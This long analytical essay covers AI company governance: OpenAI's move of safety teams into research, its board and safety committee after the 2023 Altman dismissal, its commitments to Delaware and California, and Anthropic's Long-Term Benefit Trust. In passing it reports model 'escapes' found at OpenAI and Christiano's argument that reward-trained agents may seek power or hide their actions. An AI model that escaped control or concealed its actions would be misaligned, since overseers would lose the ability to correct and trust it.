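OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible if a narrow fix would work, but a member who wants to delay a whole release has to explain why a narrower fix wouldn't be enough.

The group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and help determine what the company tests for. But the chief executive or his designate decides how much money and staff the framework gets. He also decides on releases and on changes to the framework, after the group makes a recommendation. The framework's appendix on decisions has no rule against the chief executive designating the head of research, who would then decide whether the research department's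 own model was safe enough.

That appendix assigns tasks to the advisory group, the leader of the safety organisation, the company's leadership and the board, but does not mention the Preparedness team. OpenAI could therefore dissolve the team without changing its rules on who decides. The team's formal position had probably weakened earlier, since OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that it had consolidated "all governance" under the advisory group.

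OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also leaves the group in the same position. Under the framework, staff must write down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Recommendations from the group and from outside experts inform that justification "as available and appropriate".

An advisory group whose members are company leaders with other duties depends on the reports it receives. If the people who test models work for research executives, the group learns about risks largely from the research department. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the group, left OpenAI in July 2026. Within a month, OpenAI lost both her and its head of safety systems, put the safety teams under research and, according to the Financial Times, split up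 Preparedness. The written decision rights were the same before and after July.

The rules have also lagged behind the models. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It had been rewriting the document since August 2026, but when it placed Astra at that level in September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

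### Whether safety belongs inside research

In the memo that Zeff quoted, Mark Chen justified the July merger by telling staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter, and that the company faced bigger coordination problems around safety than ever before. In a separate statement, he said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

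There is a good argument behind this. Much of a model's behaviour depends on choices that researchers make long before release, such as what the training rewards and whether the model's written reasoning stays readable. A separate team that receives the finished model two weeks before launch can add filters or ask for a delay, but it cannot easily undo those choices. Someone who works beside the people training the model can ask for a different method while it is still simple to change. If The Information was right that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, the best time to object was while researchers were designing it.

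Glaese's background also supports the merger. She was already head of alignment, so OpenAI gave a safety specialist authority over more of its research.

But involving safety staff early helps only if someone involved can refuse to let the work go ahead. Mark Chen promised safety staff a role in shaping decisions, which is less than the right to make them. Glaese is responsible for both the safety tests and the research deadlines. If a worrying test result could delay the research and she keeps to the deadline anyway, her staff have to appeal to Chen, who is responsible for the whole research programme.

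The memo also treats the faster pace as a given that safety must adapt to. The aidatumpoint newsletter singled out the sentence about this as one to read carefully, and with reason, because the pace is partly OpenAI's own choice. A head of safety who reported directly to the chief executive could tell him that the company was releasing models too fast to test them properly, whereas Jain would have to tell the people whose department sets the pace.

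The main argument for a separate team is that people who check others' work should not depend on them for promotion, money or computing power, because reporting anything unwelcome would put these at risk. According to The Next Web's summary, critics of the merger similarly argued that a safety team inside research has less structural independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

Keeping a safety team separate has drawbacks too. Other researchers can leave the team out of meetings, send it results late and come to treat its objections as a formality. They may also stop worrying about safety themselves because another team handles it. A team with its own name and leadership may also lack resources. Superalignment had both, and a public promise from the company, but Leike still complained that it struggled to get computing power.

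The two arguments concern different jobs. Making a model safer requires working closely with the people who build it, while judging whether it is safe enough to release requires some independence from them. A developer could place most of its safety staff inside research and keep a smaller group outside, with its own testers, direct access to the board and the right to hold back a release. OpenAI has moved most of its safety staff into research. Its advisory group resembles the smaller outside group, but the chief executive chooses the members and can decide without them, so it is a much weaker check than the critics want.

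Events since the merger don't settle the dispute. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays a CNBC report. Jain said the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. This counts against the prediction that a merged safety team could never hold up a product. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and had just halted some of its training, so it might have withheld the model under any structure. It is also unclear whether safety staff proposed the decision or executives made it alone.

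The attack is no better a test, because it happened within days of the merger becoming public, too soon for the new reporting line to have caused or prevented it.

Reorganising can also do harm even when the new structure is better. Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light. According to ETV Bharat, some employees saw the company's repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. For a few weeks after each reshuffle, staff may not know who reads their reports or who can act on a warning. A company that reorganises every few months risks this confusion each time, and seldom keeps one structure long enough to learn whether it works.

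### Meta, Microsoft, Google and xAI

Other developers have made similar changes, and these also look different once staff, resources, reporting lines and decision rights are considered separately.

Meta's Responsible AI team is the closest parallel to the OpenAI merger. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team, moving most members to the group that built its generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Most of them therefore kept their jobs, but their new managers were responsible for products. According to press reports at the time, the team already had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before its proposals took effect.

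In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team, who helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept its written rules and the separate Office of Responsible AI that writes them, so a reader who checked only its published policies would have seen no change.

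Microsoft's team also lost far more people in the October 2022 reorganisation than in the layoffs that made the news five months later. Those who were moved may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company, as in Meta's case, so the fall from 30 to seven may overstate the company's loss.

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was a panel of eight people from outside the company. Google announced it in late March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April, before it had held any of the four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member had already resigned.

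The council could only advise, so cancelling it took away no decision-making power, and it was too short-lived to have influenced anything. But Google lost a group of advisers whose careers did not depend on it, and its staff showed that they could force a change in oversight that management had not wanted. Whether the change was for the better depends on what one thinks of the objection to James. That objection was about who should sit on the council, not how much power it should have.

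It is unclear how much of a safety team xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to begin with. In July 2025 safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for releasing its Grok 4 model without publishing a safety report. In January 2026 CNN reported that three members of xAI's already small safety team had left in the weeks before a scandal over Grok producing sexualised images of real people. The following month a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Musk responded that safety was everyone's job there.

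One anonymous former employee is weak evidence, and people who leave a company on bad terms may exaggerate. But three departures from a very small team could remove much of its capacity, even though the same number would hardly matter at a larger developer. Musk's answer is the most extreme version of the case for integration. If everyone is responsible for safety but it is nobody's main job, Bovens's problem of many hands becomes acute, because after a failure the board has no particular person to ask what the tests found.

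### Founders who control the votes

At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders' voting power limits what any reorganisation can achieve. Both companies have a class of stock with ten votes per share. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, held about 61% of the votes, though he owned a much smaller part of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, neither of whom is Alphabet's chief executive, together held slightly more than half of its votes.

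Suppose Meta's board created an independent safety team, gave its head a veto over releases, and let only the directors remove her. If she blocked a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, he could vote to replace the directors at the next annual meeting, and the new board could abolish the veto. The directors would know this when deciding whether to support her. The arrangement could still make a difference, since replacing a board over a safety dispute would be slow, public and embarrassing, and the law would bind the new directors too. At Alphabet, Page and Brin would have to vote together to replace the board, or one of them would need support from other stockholders.

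## OpenAI's board: new directors and lasting control

In November 2023, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and no founder held a majority of the votes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had one vote as a director. The board dismissed him on a Friday. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. No other event at an AI developer has tested as directly whether a board's formal control over a chief executive gives it control in practice.

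### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chairman. Four votes were enough only because three other directors had left earlier that year, since a board of nine would have required five.

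The directors announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They gave very few details, according to the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and to any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

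Under the deal that ended the dispute, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board.

The directors never lost their legal powers. No court or stockholder overruled them, and they could have refused to take Altman back, but they might then have governed a company with almost no staff. In exchange for their agreement, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. Altman rejoined the board less than four months later, in March 2024.

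### Why the directors lost confidence in Altman

People disagree about whether OpenAI's staff and investors defeated a legitimate check on management or reversed a bad decision that the board had never properly explained.

Toner has given the fullest account for the first view. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She gave five examples, which *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* examines one by one. The best known is that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, had given it inaccurate information about safety processes, and had lied to other directors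 to get her removed after she published a paper he disliked.

Some of these complaints are more serious than others. Altman may not have thought the ChatGPT launch worth mentioning to the board, because it was a free preview of technology much like what OpenAI already sold to developers, and hardly anyone there expected it to become so popular. Misleading directors about safety processes would be much worse, because they have few other ways to find out what those processes are. Toner's argument doesn't depend on any one example. She said that Altman could always explain an individual case, but that the four directors eventually concluded they couldn't believe what he told them.

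The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Taylor said the firm's review concluded that the old board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It said the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.

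This contradicts Toner less than it seems to. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes him, without thinking that any of the company's products are dangerous. But if directors rely on him for information about safety and can't believe what he tells them, they can't oversee safety. The board may therefore have been unable to do its job even if the dismissal was "not based on product safety". Outsiders can't examine the evidence because OpenAI published only the summary. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that employees, the press and the public had not seen the full report.

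Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which suggests that the three earlier departures mattered a great deal.

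Parts of his testimony support the other side. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

The board did not properly hold Altman to account under Bovens's definition, because it imposed a consequence without first hearing his explanation. The employees, who had not seen the memo, then forced the board to reverse its decision. Their letter is good evidence that they wanted Altman back and expected OpenAI to collapse without him, but it is little evidence of whether he had misled anyone. The directors may well have had good reasons to distrust him and still have handled the dismissal badly.

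Toner and McCauley concluded that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves when doing so conflicts with profit, and that governments must regulate them. Someone who blames the previous board's inexperience would want better directors instead. OpenAI's new board was closer to the second remedy, since it included several people who had run large organisations.

### Who has joined and left the board

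The table covers the nonprofit's board, which became the board of the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. The last column counts directors who had worked on AI safety or AI policy.

| Date | Joined | Left | Directors afterwards | AI safety or policy background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vote of 17 November 2023 | | | 6 | 2 (Sutskever, Toner) |
| November 2023 | Taylor, Summers | Altman, Brockman, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 3 | 0 |
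| March 2024 | Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | | 7 | 0 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | | 8 | 0 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | | 9 | 1 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | | 10 | 1 |
| By June 2026 | | Simo, Summers | 8 | 1 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | | 10 | 1 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | | 11 | 2 |

The count for June 2026 comes from OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the later ones assume that nobody left during the summer.

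Two of the six directors from November 2023 (33%), Altman and D'Angelo, were on the board in September 2026. Only one of the six (17%), D'Angelo, had served throughout, because Altman had lost his seat and regained it. D'Angelo was also the only director still on the board of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman and Brockman, the two executives whom those four had removed from their posts, were still running the company. In August 2026 The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* described Brockman as having gained enormous power as other senior leaders left.

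The board has been stable since Altman rejoined it. Five of the seven directors in March 2024 remained two and a half years later. The board averaged nine members over that time, so two departures give a separation rate of about 9% a year. People left OpenAI's two main safety posts at roughly nine times that rate, although both figures are based on only a few departures.

The two later exits had little to do with oversight. Simo became one of OpenAI's senior executives in 2025. Summers resigned that November after his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were published, and said he was withdrawing from public commitments.

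Most of the new directors have backgrounds in business, finance or government. NTD reported that the directors added in March 2024 included Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Nakasone is a retired general who ran the National Security Agency. Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined while OpenAI was considering becoming a for-profit company, and Taylor praised his record in complex commercial environments, according to The Verge's *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board*.

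Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the financial company BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Vince has experience of restraining colleagues, since he was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, as the OpenAI Foundation noted. But a bank can estimate its likely losses from long records of past losses, and nobody has a comparable record for AI models.

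No director had worked on AI safety from late November 2023 until August 2024, when Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board. A looser definition would count McCauley, a member of the old board, because she had advised a research centre on AI governance. On that definition, half of the old board had a relevant background, compared with two of the 11 directors now.

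The foundation has no stockholders, so its existing directors choose new directors. Altman is a director, so he can help choose the people who oversee him. Nobody has shown that he picked any of the directors who joined after him. Even if he didn't, the board might prefer candidates who are comfortable with him. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because OpenAI doesn't publish the names of rejected candidates.

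### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Its members were Altman, three independent directors (D'Angelo, Seligman and Taylor, who chaired it) and five senior employees, including Aleksander Mądry and Lilian Weng. The members who understood the models best therefore worked for Altman, and the independent directors had no background in AI safety. In *OpenAI has a new safety team*, Roth asked how safe the arrangement could be with the company's own directors in charge. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board, which included four committee members.

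In September 2024, after that review, OpenAI removed Altman and the employees from the committee. Kolter became chairman, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. The committee also gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The Verge compared the committee to Meta's Oversight Board, which can make binding rulings on Meta's content decisions, but pointed out that nobody on the Oversight Board is a director of Meta. All four members of OpenAI's committee were OpenAI directors, which made them less independent than the Oversight Board's members but gave them votes on who should run the company.

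A resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's powers. OpenAI has not published it, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners and lawyers that includes a former OpenAI employee. Outsiders therefore know about the powers mainly from what OpenAI has told regulators.

A year later OpenAI reorganised its legal structure. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, with its own board. The committee stayed with the foundation. All the foundation's directors except Kolter also became directors of the company. OpenAI defended this overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. Kolter can attend the company board's meetings but cannot vote.

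### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI originally proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. Before it could restructure, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as its beneficiary. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

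Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the signed California terms. The main ones are these:

- Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, without the usual balancing against investors' interests.
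- The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must have no seat on the company's board.
- Members of one of the foundation's committees must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter.

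California's terms also require a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean OpenAI needs the committee's consent before each release, or only that the committee can withhold consent if it decides to intervene. The *Preparedness Framework* fits the weaker meaning better, because it lets the chief executive decide and the committee review his decision. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general but doesn't have to publish it.

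The foundation's power to appoint directors depends on a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up. The foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to any change that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general cannot veto the change under these terms, but he could ask a court to intervene if he thought the foundation's directors were betraying its mission.

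Investors also have some power over the directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring took effect, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. If the foundation had opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74) would have had to support it. Such a vote was unlikely to succeed, but removal will become easier if new investment shrinks the foundation's share.

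The overlap between the boards is a more immediate problem. The people who are supposed to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting the mission are mostly those directors themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that the power to dismiss directors means little if the people who hold it are loyal mainly to the company. California requires annual training on their separate duties, which may help a director who is confused about them but not one who sees the conflict and favours the company anyway.

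The committee also has a financial conflict. It belongs to the foundation, which will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Halting a profitable model could therefore cost the foundation money that it would otherwise give away, but a catastrophe would also destroy the value of its shares.

Critics disagree about how much the terms achieve. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, but it lasted only five days. Not For Private Gain regretted the restructuring but called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. Nathan Calvin, who signed its statement, told Fortune (2025) that the commitments could be "just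 the words on paper" or could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously.

The statement also named five things to look for over the following year. One was a new, independent foundation director with relevant expertise, whom OpenAI appointed in September 2026. Another was a separate chief executive for the foundation. OpenAI began looking for an executive director in March 2026 but had named nobody by the middle of the year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). The group also wanted full-time staff for the committee, because part-time directors can't easily check the work of thousands of employees.

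### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on how people judge the models' answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, served as a trustee at Anthropic, and joined the US government body that tests advanced AI models, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

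Reports differed on his role. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he became a director of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be one of its directors, a member of the Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore vote to halt a model or replace a company director, but he cannot vote on the company's budget or on whether to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

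According to the announcement, he will also recuse himself, as a government adviser, from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals restrict his work for the government but not his work at OpenAI. As a result, CAISI can no longer use one of its leading specialists to evaluate any developer's models.

Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire government officials to influence regulation. Christiano's recusals only partly answer that, since he could still advise colleagues on policy. But he would be an odd choice of lobbyist, because on the day of the announcement he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a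 catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these numbers were his personal beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do all of AI research, and that each improvement would then make them better at finding the next one, possibly fast enough to produce superintelligent systems. He also argued that because developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, the agents could come to seek power or hide their actions. He thought recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical worry.

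He said he was joining because OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. Saying this publicly on his first day gave the company less reassurance than it might have wanted. It would also make it easier for outsiders to ask why if he later resigned or lost his seat. Still, a company can appoint a prominent critic to improve its reputation and then outvote him.

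Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's requirement for a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. California's wording is less clear, because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) in addition to the committee's chair. If "current" covers anyone who is a director at the deadline of 28 October 2026, Christiano counts. If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he doesn't, and one of the longer-serving directors also had to leave the company's board by the deadline. OpenAI's description supports the second reading, since it says a second director will "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board.

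The difference affects how many people sit on both boards. After his appointment, 82% of the foundation's directors (nine of 11) were also directors of the company, down from 88% (seven of eight) in June. Moving an existing director off the company's board would have cut the figure to 73% (eight of 11). OpenAI instead added three directors that summer, two to both boards and one to the foundation's alone.

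### The five questions applied to the board

The committee can halt a release, and its members' names are public. This is a real change from May 2024, when it could only make recommendations. Halting a release probably takes a majority vote. If all four members from September 2024 are still there, Christiano is the fifth, and he and Kolter would need one more vote from D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, who are all directors of the company. Christiano and Kolter, the two members with a background in AI safety, have no vote on the company's own board.

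The foundation's board can appoint and remove the committee's members. California's memorandum and Delaware's list of commitments name Kolter as the first chair, but neither limits the reasons the board could replace him. California must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which might not include changes to its membership. Delaware must receive notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which might include replacing the chair. The unpublished resolution could contain stronger protection.

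The old board gave the public hardly any reasons for dismissing Altman. He and the departing directors eventually had to answer questions from WilmerHale's lawyers, but the people who had forced his return did not have to justify it to anyone. The attorneys general can now question the foundation's directors at regular meetings, which is probably the largest gain in accountability since 2023.

Whether the right people faced consequences depends on which decision one thinks was wrong. If Altman misled the board, he lost his job for five days and his board seat for under four months, while three of the directors who objected lost their seats permanently. If the directors were wrong to dismiss him, they lost their seats for that mistake, except D'Angelo, who had voted with them. Because he stayed, it is harder to describe the changes as a simple purge of Altman's opponents.

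The committee can now restrain management without trying to dismiss anyone, which the 2023 board could not easily do. Staff who would leave with Altman might accept a two-month delay to a model. But they and the investors would have more to lose from a confrontation now than when OpenAI was worth $86 billion, and the directors know how the last confrontation ended. The incidents of 2026 gave the committee occasions to use its power. To judge how it responded, the attorneys general would need records, made at the time of its decisions, showing that it considered only the mission. Not For Private Gain asked them to require such records, but neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's published list requires them.

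## Anthropic's trust and the directors it elects

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors but hold no shares and have no jobs at the company. This avoids the overlap at OpenAI, where most of the people who run the foundation also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it wanted more than the legal form of a public benefit corporation, which doesn't make directors answer to the public.

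Anthropic disclosed much more about the arrangement on 26 October 2026, when it filed a registration statement, the document a company must submit before it sells shares to the American public. It went public in mid-November.

### One share and four seats

The trust owns a single share of a special class, Class T. The share gives no right to profits and no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the company's plan from the start for this power to grow in stages. The trust elected its first director in 2024 and now has the right to fill four of the seven seats.

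The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees would have to replace any directors unwilling to dismiss him with ones who were willing, and those directors would then have to win a board vote.

The founders control the other three seats. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. The seven co-founders hold this share through a jointly owned company, in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agree can therefore fill all three seats, although the holdings in the prospectus suggest that the seven together own only about a tenth of Anthropic's shares. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders'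 votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Class F share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three continuing founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

Public investors can thus lose any ordinary vote even if they all agree, and Anthropic warns them of this in the filing. The founders have less power than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, because he can vote out the whole board, while they cannot vote out the directors the trust elects.

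thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. On thezvi's reading, employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff, if thezvi is right, have a formal say in whether to overrule the trust.

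Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, an override that was part of the design from the beginning. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued early on that this provision could leave the trust with little real power, since outsiders did not know how large the supermajority had to be. If the threshold were very high, nearly all the owners would have to agree to change the trust's powers, but a lower one might let a few large investors and the founders remove those powers whenever they disliked how the trust used them.

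The answer was still unavailable shortly before the flotation. On 7 October, loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which loops thought might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way, was not public either.

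Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The registration statement gives investors a much fuller description of the trust's powers. It is unclear whether the complete trust agreement is also public, and the trust's strength depends heavily on the agreement's exact wording.

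### Nine trustees in three years

The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. The sitting trustees elect new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, so management has some influence over who oversees it, but the trustees decide. The table lists everyone who has served since Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, with their status as of late October 2026.

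| Trustee | Main background | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | September 2023 | in post | |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health and development | September 2023 | by October 2026 | unclear |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | September 2023 | by October 2026 | unclear |
| Jason Matheny | Security policy, head of the think tank RAND | September 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
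| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | September 2023 | April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | in post | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | in post | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | in post | |

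Lichtenberg dates Bernanke's arrival to June, but Anthropic (2026) announced it on 9 July. The fifth seat was vacant in late October.

Only one of the five original trustees, Shah, is still there. Nine people have served and five have left, which gives a separation rate of between 40% and 50% a year, depending on when Bahl and Robinson left. After Sam Altman rejoined OpenAI's board, it lost about 9% of its directors a year. The trust looks far less stable on this measure, but the comparison is weak evidence of which body is the better overseer. Matheny and Christiano left partly or wholly because of commitments elsewhere, and a trustee who steps down to avoid a conflict of interest protects the trust's independence. It would have been worse for Christiano to stay while he worked for the government body that tests Anthropic's models.

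The delays in replacing trustees probably did more harm. From April 2024 until Fontaine joined in June 2025, the trust had only three members, Shah, Bahl and Robinson. Two of the trust's directors joined Anthropic's board during those 14 months, when two trustees were enough for a majority. The trust shrank to three again when Cuéllar left, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It stayed at three until Stubbs joined, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

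Anthropic's filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but since Christiano's departure, no trustee has come from a career in AI safety research. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI. That background is useful for reading a risk assessment, but it isn't the same as knowing how a model might deceive its testers. thezvi thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

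That may be a reasonable choice, since trustees don't test models and a former central banker has more experience than most safety researchers of making unpopular decisions under pressure. But trustees with no background in the subject need someone to tell them which risks are worth fighting over, and most of the people best able to advise them work for Anthropic. A trust with its own technical staff would need those people less.

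### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. In *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, Constantin (2026) connected the appointment to the company's disputes with the US government, including a Pentagon blacklist and arguments over export controls.

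The move creates a problem with the trustees' incentives. Trustees lose nothing if a cautious decision lowers Anthropic's value, but an executive's equity could be worth a great deal. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. Nobody has shown that Cuéllar was lenient with management, and outsiders do not know when he and Anthropic began discussing the post. But current and future trustees now know that serving on the trust can lead to a senior job at the company.

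One can reply that Anthropic now has an executive with an overseer's judgement. Cuéllar spent months considering the company's conduct from the trust's point of view. As an executive he can object to a plan while it is still a draft, whereas the trust receives a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. He also knows what worries the trustees and could warn colleagues before they propose something the trust would oppose.

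He is well informed, and his advice may well improve some of the company's decisions, but he has given up the position that protected his judgement. As a trustee, he had a vote on who filled most of the board, and the chief executive could not dismiss him. He now works for the chief executive, in a job that concerns governments more than releases. If he disagrees with a launch, he can only advise against it. His seat on the trust is vacant for now.

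A compulsory wait of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would have kept some of the benefit and made the job less tempting. Any conflict-of-interest rules the trust has did not require him to wait.
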